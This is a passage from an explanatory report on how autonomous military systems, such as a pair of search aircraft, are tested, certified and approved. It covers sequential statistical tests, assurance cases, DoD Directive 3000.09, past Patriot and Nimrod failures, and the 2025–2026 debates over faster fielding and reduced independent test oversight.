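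3. If the score falls to −2.94, the team stops and accepts the system. If it rises to 2.94, the team stops and rejects it. Both limits come from the logarithm of 0.95/0.05.

With no failures, the team can accept the system after 72 missions. One failure raises this to 112, and two failures in the first eight missions are enough to reject it. A fixed-length test with the same risks takes 181 missions, while the sequential test takes about 107 on average if the true failure rate is 1%. The rule allows for the repeated checks, so it avoids the mistake of extending a 300-mission test after a failure.

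Defence programmes find this awkward to organise. Wojton and colleagues explain that officials often fix the number of runs, the conditions and the budget years in advance. The next run may also start before analysts have scored the last one, and the people involved may disagree about whether a run failed. Such disagreements are likely to be common with autonomous systems, because a surprising route may be a fault or a good idea.

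The two views concern different claims, so they conflict less than they appear to. Wald's test can settle whether the failure rate over a defined set of missions is nearer to 1% or 5%. It doesn't need to cover every situation, just as an opinion poll doesn't need to reach every voter. Better statistics cannot answer Tate's objection, which concerns situations that are outside that set or so rare within it that no affordable sample will include them. Yet in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019), Tate also expects that there will always be some form of certification, licensing or acceptance test, and officials will have to set a standard for passing it.

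Seventy-two clean missions with randomly chosen winds, detection times and drivers would be a good reason to let the two aircraft search for similar vehicles in similar country, but not to send them after a driver who had watched the tests.

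## From test evidence to approval for use

Even with a good flight record, an official must still decide who may use the two aircraft, over what ground and in which weather. The evidence is hard to combine because it includes a proof about the monitor, thousands of simulated runs, a few hundred flights and the opinions of operators. An *assurance case* brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The Department of Defense recommends this method for autonomous systems.

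### An assurance case for the two aircraft

The team starts with a top claim and divides it into subclaims until it can support each one directly with evidence. The top claim has to include the conditions of use, because aircraft that are acceptable over desert may be unacceptable over a town. Suppose the team claims that the two aircraft, supervised by one operator, are acceptable for finding and following a single vehicle over unpopulated open country, in daylight and in winds of up to 10 metres a second. The case might look like this:

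| Subclaim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft stay inside their area and apart from each other. | A model check of the monitor's rules, flights with software written to break the limits, and 300 missions without a breach | The autonomy and the monitor use the same satellite-navigation receiver. |
| They find the vehicle and keep it in view. | Simulated searches in many conditions, and flights against ten human drivers | Ten drivers are few, and none had studied the aircraft. |
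| The operator can tell what the aircraft are doing and can stop them. | Trials in which the aircraft make deliberate mistakes, and tests of the separate control link | The operators in the trials were expecting mistakes. |

The evidence about drivers is the weakest. Even if none of the ten drivers escaped, the chance of the next one escaping could be as high as 26%. The team can recruit more drivers or narrow the top claim to vehicles whose drivers are not trying to escape. Narrowing the claim is easier, but it helps only if commanders can tell in advance which drivers will not try to escape.

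Doubts about subclaims also add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of three subclaims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%. To be 95% sure of all three even in that worst case, the assessor needs to be about 98.3% sure of each.

Even then, the top claim could be false, because none of the subclaims covers an unlisted harm such as a neglected search. A reviewer therefore has to examine the step from the subclaims to the top claim as closely as the evidence.

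British defence engineers have long experience with *safety cases*, which are assurance cases about safety, including one that failed. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. People who start from a conclusion tend to collect evidence that supports it. One remedy is to pay a second team to look for ways the claim could be false, and to give that team's unresolved objections to the official who signs the approval.

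### The American rules for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not apply to the two search aircraft, because it excludes unarmed vehicles. If one of them carried a small warhead and attacked only vehicles its operator had selected, it would be a *semi-autonomous* weapon and need no special approval. If it could select and attack a vehicle by itself once activated, it would be an *autonomous* weapon, and senior officials would have to approve it twice unless it fell under one of a few exceptions, such as the one for supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

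| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human control | The design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and procedures allow it. |
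| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do. | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. |
| After approval | | A monitoring regime is in place. |

The directive also requires every such weapon, whether or not it needs senior approval, to go through realistic developmental and operational testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". It does not prescribe a method or specify how much analysis is enough. A team cannot analyse a behaviour it has never seen, but it can search for new behaviours in simulation, explain each one that appears and estimate how often others are still turning up. Reviewers can judge how thorough that work was, but they cannot treat it as proof that no unanticipated behaviours remain.

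The directive also doesn't set an acceptable failure rate. It requires testing to a standard that matches the possible consequences of an attack on the wrong target. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing such attacks to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. Without the mission condition, a weapon could meet the definition by never firing. The definition is reasonable, but it leaves the most important number, the acceptable failure rate, to the officials who sign the approval.

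The public cannot easily check how officials use this discretion. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. A provision drafted in Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would add notification requirements for these waivers to federal law.

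The boundary between the two classes of weapon also affects how much scrutiny a system gets. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* considers a swarm of drones sent against a formation that another aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for them one by one, or whether that would make it an autonomous weapon that nobody has reviewed. Testers could put this situation into a vignette, but the department would first have to decide how the swarm should behave.

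Two other documents govern the tests themselves. Instruction 5000.89, issued in November 2020, sets general test rules for defence programmes, and the weapons directive relies on it for repeated testing against cyber attack. In December 2024, the Pentagon's operational test office issued Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These rules can apply to an unarmed aircraft that the weapons directive does not cover.

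#### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, so a programme that began under the 2023 text may have to seek its second approval under different rules.

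The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but requires rigorous testing. It orders officials to submit standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days and to plan a test range for these systems. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

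#### British and NATO practice

Britain's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, current as of November 2024. It covers AI across defence, whereas the American directive covers only weapons. It also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises the policy's standard for human control as "appropriate human oversight", which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase.

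NATO adopted its *Principles of Responsible Use* for military AI in October 2021. Its reliability principle is similar to the one in the American directive: both call for explicit, well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. NATO adds that this testing can include the certification procedures of the alliance or its members. The American rules are more specific about who must approve a weapon, but neither text specifies how many test flights are enough.

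### Certifying one task at a time

The Department of Defense also recommends *task-based certification*, in which officials approve a system for specified tasks in specified conditions rather than approving the whole system at once. Aviation authorities license pilots in much the same way. In the United States, a new private pilot normally needs at least 40 hours of flying and a test with an examiner to get a licence. The pilot then needs a further rating to fly in cloud and another to captain a large jet.

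Officials might first permit the two aircraft to search an area and return home, and later to share detections, join each other and follow a vehicle as evidence accumulates. This gives users something useful early and keeps each claim narrow enough to test. If the aircraft begin to lose vehicles among trees, officials can withdraw permission to follow vehicles without grounding the aircraft. Operators of the Perseverance rover widened its planner's permissions in much the same way.

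The main objection is that an examiner can infer less from testing software than from testing a pilot. A pilot's flight test lasts an hour or two and samples only a few situations, but the examiner can draw wide conclusions from it because people have broadly similar abilities. Somebody who lands well in a crosswind from the left will probably cope with one from the right, and will also recognise a cow on the runway without having practised for it. The examiner cannot assume the same of software, because a network that tracks a white truck perfectly may lose a green one, or may have learned to recognise the dust behind a truck and fail after rain, when there is no dust.

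Tasks can also interfere with each other. Five certified tasks can form 20 ordered pairs, and testing each task by itself covers none of the changeovers between them. If every test of joining starts with a full battery, an aircraft could pass the tests for searching, joining and returning and still fail in service. It may receive a detection after 40 minutes of searching, fly off to join its partner and then have too little charge to get home.

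Testers can measure how well competence carries over to new conditions by keeping some conditions secret from the developer. If the aircraft succeed on 98% of missions in familiar conditions but 80% in the secret ones, officials know not to extend the permission. Testers can also certify common sequences of tasks as tasks in their own right, starting each task from the state in which the previous one would leave the aircraft. Pilots must be examined individually, but every copy of the same software version makes decisions in the same way. One large set of tests can therefore cover the decision-making of a hundred aircraft, provided that their sensors and computers match, though any flaw the tests miss will be in all of them.

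These replies answer the objection for conditions close to the tested ones, and a monitor can reduce the evidence needed for the limits it enforces. But the replies do not justify the broad trust that a pilot's licence conveys. It makes sense to structure approval like a licence, with separate ratings that officials can add and withdraw, but to require far more evidence for each rating than an examiner would ask of a person.

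### Monitoring and retesting after fielding

An approval applies to the version and conditions that the team tested, and both will change. Department of Defense policy has several triggers for further work on a weapon:

| What changes | What has to follow |
|---|---|
| The software | Tests to confirm that critical safety features have not deteriorated, automated where feasible |
| An operating state, such as a new "return by another route" mode | Extra tests of behaviour in that state |
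| The permitted moves between states | Possibly a new operational test of the whole system |
| The surroundings, the incoming data or the way people use the system | A check on whether more testing is needed |
| The algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures, so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers them | Both senior reviews again |

The rules on operating states suit a monitor with four clearly separate states but are harder to apply to a neural network, because retraining can alter the network's behaviour everywhere without adding a state. The directive also calls for engineers to be able to correct bad behaviour quickly, and each correction is a change that needs testing. A programme can make quick corrections and still test each one only if it can rerun a large set of tests automatically, so it has to build the simulator and the test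 library before fielding the system.

After every change that affects behaviour, testers have to run at least some tests of the complete mission, not only the tests for the part that changed. If engineers alter the route planner, for example, a new route gives the camera a different angle, and the software that recognises trucks may never have processed images of them from that angle. Retesting only searching and joining would leave that software out.

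Changes in the surroundings are harder to notice because they don't come with a new version number. The team can decide in advance what numbers will trigger an investigation. Suppose the monitor took over on 2% of missions during testing. If that rate still held in service, the chance of 8 or more takeovers in the first 100 missions would be about one in 1,000. If that many occur, the team should look for the cause, which might be stronger winds, a worn sensor or drivers who have learned how the aircraft search.

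The American Patriot air-defence missile shows how a change in use can make a working system fail. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi missile that then killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's auditors reported in 1992 that the battery had been running for about 100 hours without a restart, much longer than its designers had expected. A small rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place. The Army already had data from Israel showing that accuracy declined after eight hours of continuous running. It had warned users about "very long" running times without specifying how long. The corrected software arrived the day after the attack.

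### Matching trust to the evidence

The Patriot failed in the opposite way in 2003, when it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. According to *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, ITEA Journal, 2024), earlier testing had included a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties in the war, many with features that the tests had left out. A test programme of that size would have been unlikely to reveal a failure rate of one in 10,000.

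The Patriot's operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the missiles, but their training had taught them to trust the system, which had also just intercepted all nine of the ballistic missiles it engaged. Razin and Alexander conclude that testers should aim for *calibrated trust*, in which people rely on a system only as far as its performance justifies. Success at one task can raise people's trust in a system at another task, but the Patriot's record against missiles was no evidence that it could recognise a friendly aircraft. Certifying the system task by task would at least have separated its record against missiles from its record at identifying aircraft.

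Razin and Alexander also point out that different people need different evidence. An operator has to know what the system is meant to do and when it will do it, while a developmental tester needs to see much more of how it works. An operator will therefore not learn when to intervene from an assurance case written for a reviewing board. Explanations do not automatically help, since some research suggests that the mere appearance of transparency can reassure users. Razin and Alexander argue that testers have to keep assessing trust and performance because both change with use.

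Programme managers, who must deliver equipment on time and within budget, need a different kind of confidence. In the ITEA Journal of March 2026, Agte and colleagues explain why these managers tend to choose proven technology. Managers rate a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale of *technology readiness levels*. According to Agte and colleagues, even when an older system and an autonomous one have the same rating, the older one is easier to choose, although it will perform worse. A new component that fails shortly before a major review can delay the whole programme. The US Navy's electromagnetic catapult, which replaced steam on its newest aircraft carriers, became widely known for such delays.

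Agte and colleagues propose testing new technology outside any programme's schedule, as they did when they flew a missile's termination system on a NASA aircraft. Engineers can then find a fault, fix it and fly again without delaying a missile programme. The journal's editorial, *Continuous Agile Development and Field Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2026), praises the approach for giving managers a practical route that existing readiness scales lack.

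The proposal addresses a real incentive, since a manager whose programme already depends on a component has good reason to hope that the tests find no problems. But a readiness level, which describes how mature a technology is and in what kind of environment engineers have demonstrated it, gives little information about the range of decisions a system will face. This limitation matters more for an aircraft that plans its own route, which could reach a high level after many flights in easy conditions, than for a termination system with fixed rules.

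### Speed and independence

Congress created an independent operational test office in the Pentagon in 1983 because managers, suppliers and the armed services all want a new weapon to succeed. The office's director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Razin and Alexander, one of whom worked in that office, similarly argue that suppliers gain from as much trust in their product as possible, whether or not that trust is justified.

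In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. The department said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and it expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected that the smaller office might be unable to oversee important programmes properly. The services still run their own operational tests, but the cut left fewer people who can challenge a test plan without answering to the service that wants the weapon.

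Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and argues that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The strategy still includes experiments. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"* describes one of its projects, Swarm Forge, as a competition to discover, test and expand new ways of fighting with AI. Such trials can quickly show whether troops find a system useful, but the people running them are also looking for something to field.

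Supporters of faster approval make a serious argument that delay leaves troops without equipment that might protect them and gives rivals time to catch up. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that any policy in this field may be out of date within six months and must account for what adversaries are doing. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update of the directive as a Pentagon official, said he was not especially worried about another revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

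Commanders do have that incentive, since none wants a weapon that attacks friendly troops, but it is weaker for rare failures, which a commander may never see in a short trial. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the presidential memorandum to ask how he would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths if the new rules shortened testing. Gallego also warned that an enemy might provoke a hastily fielded weapon into an accident on an ally's territory so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. Ordinary reliability tests would miss this danger.

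The directive's 2023 text requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it also allows weapons that select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. If officials approve such a weapon, its behaviour after activation depends on its design and on the quality of the tests. A department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the 2023 text does not require that.

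*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report in which Congress's auditors found that the department's AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow its own guidelines. They surveyed projects including systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. The finding is evidence that written rules are not enough, though it does not show that any particular weapon is unsafe.

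Some legislators want to put the rules into law, which would make them harder for a defence secretary to relax. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee included the directive's review process in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft also sets criteria for testing and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A shared record of near misses would be particularly useful because a single programme has too few to learn much from.

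The draft would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected against opponents who adapt. In the same year, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.
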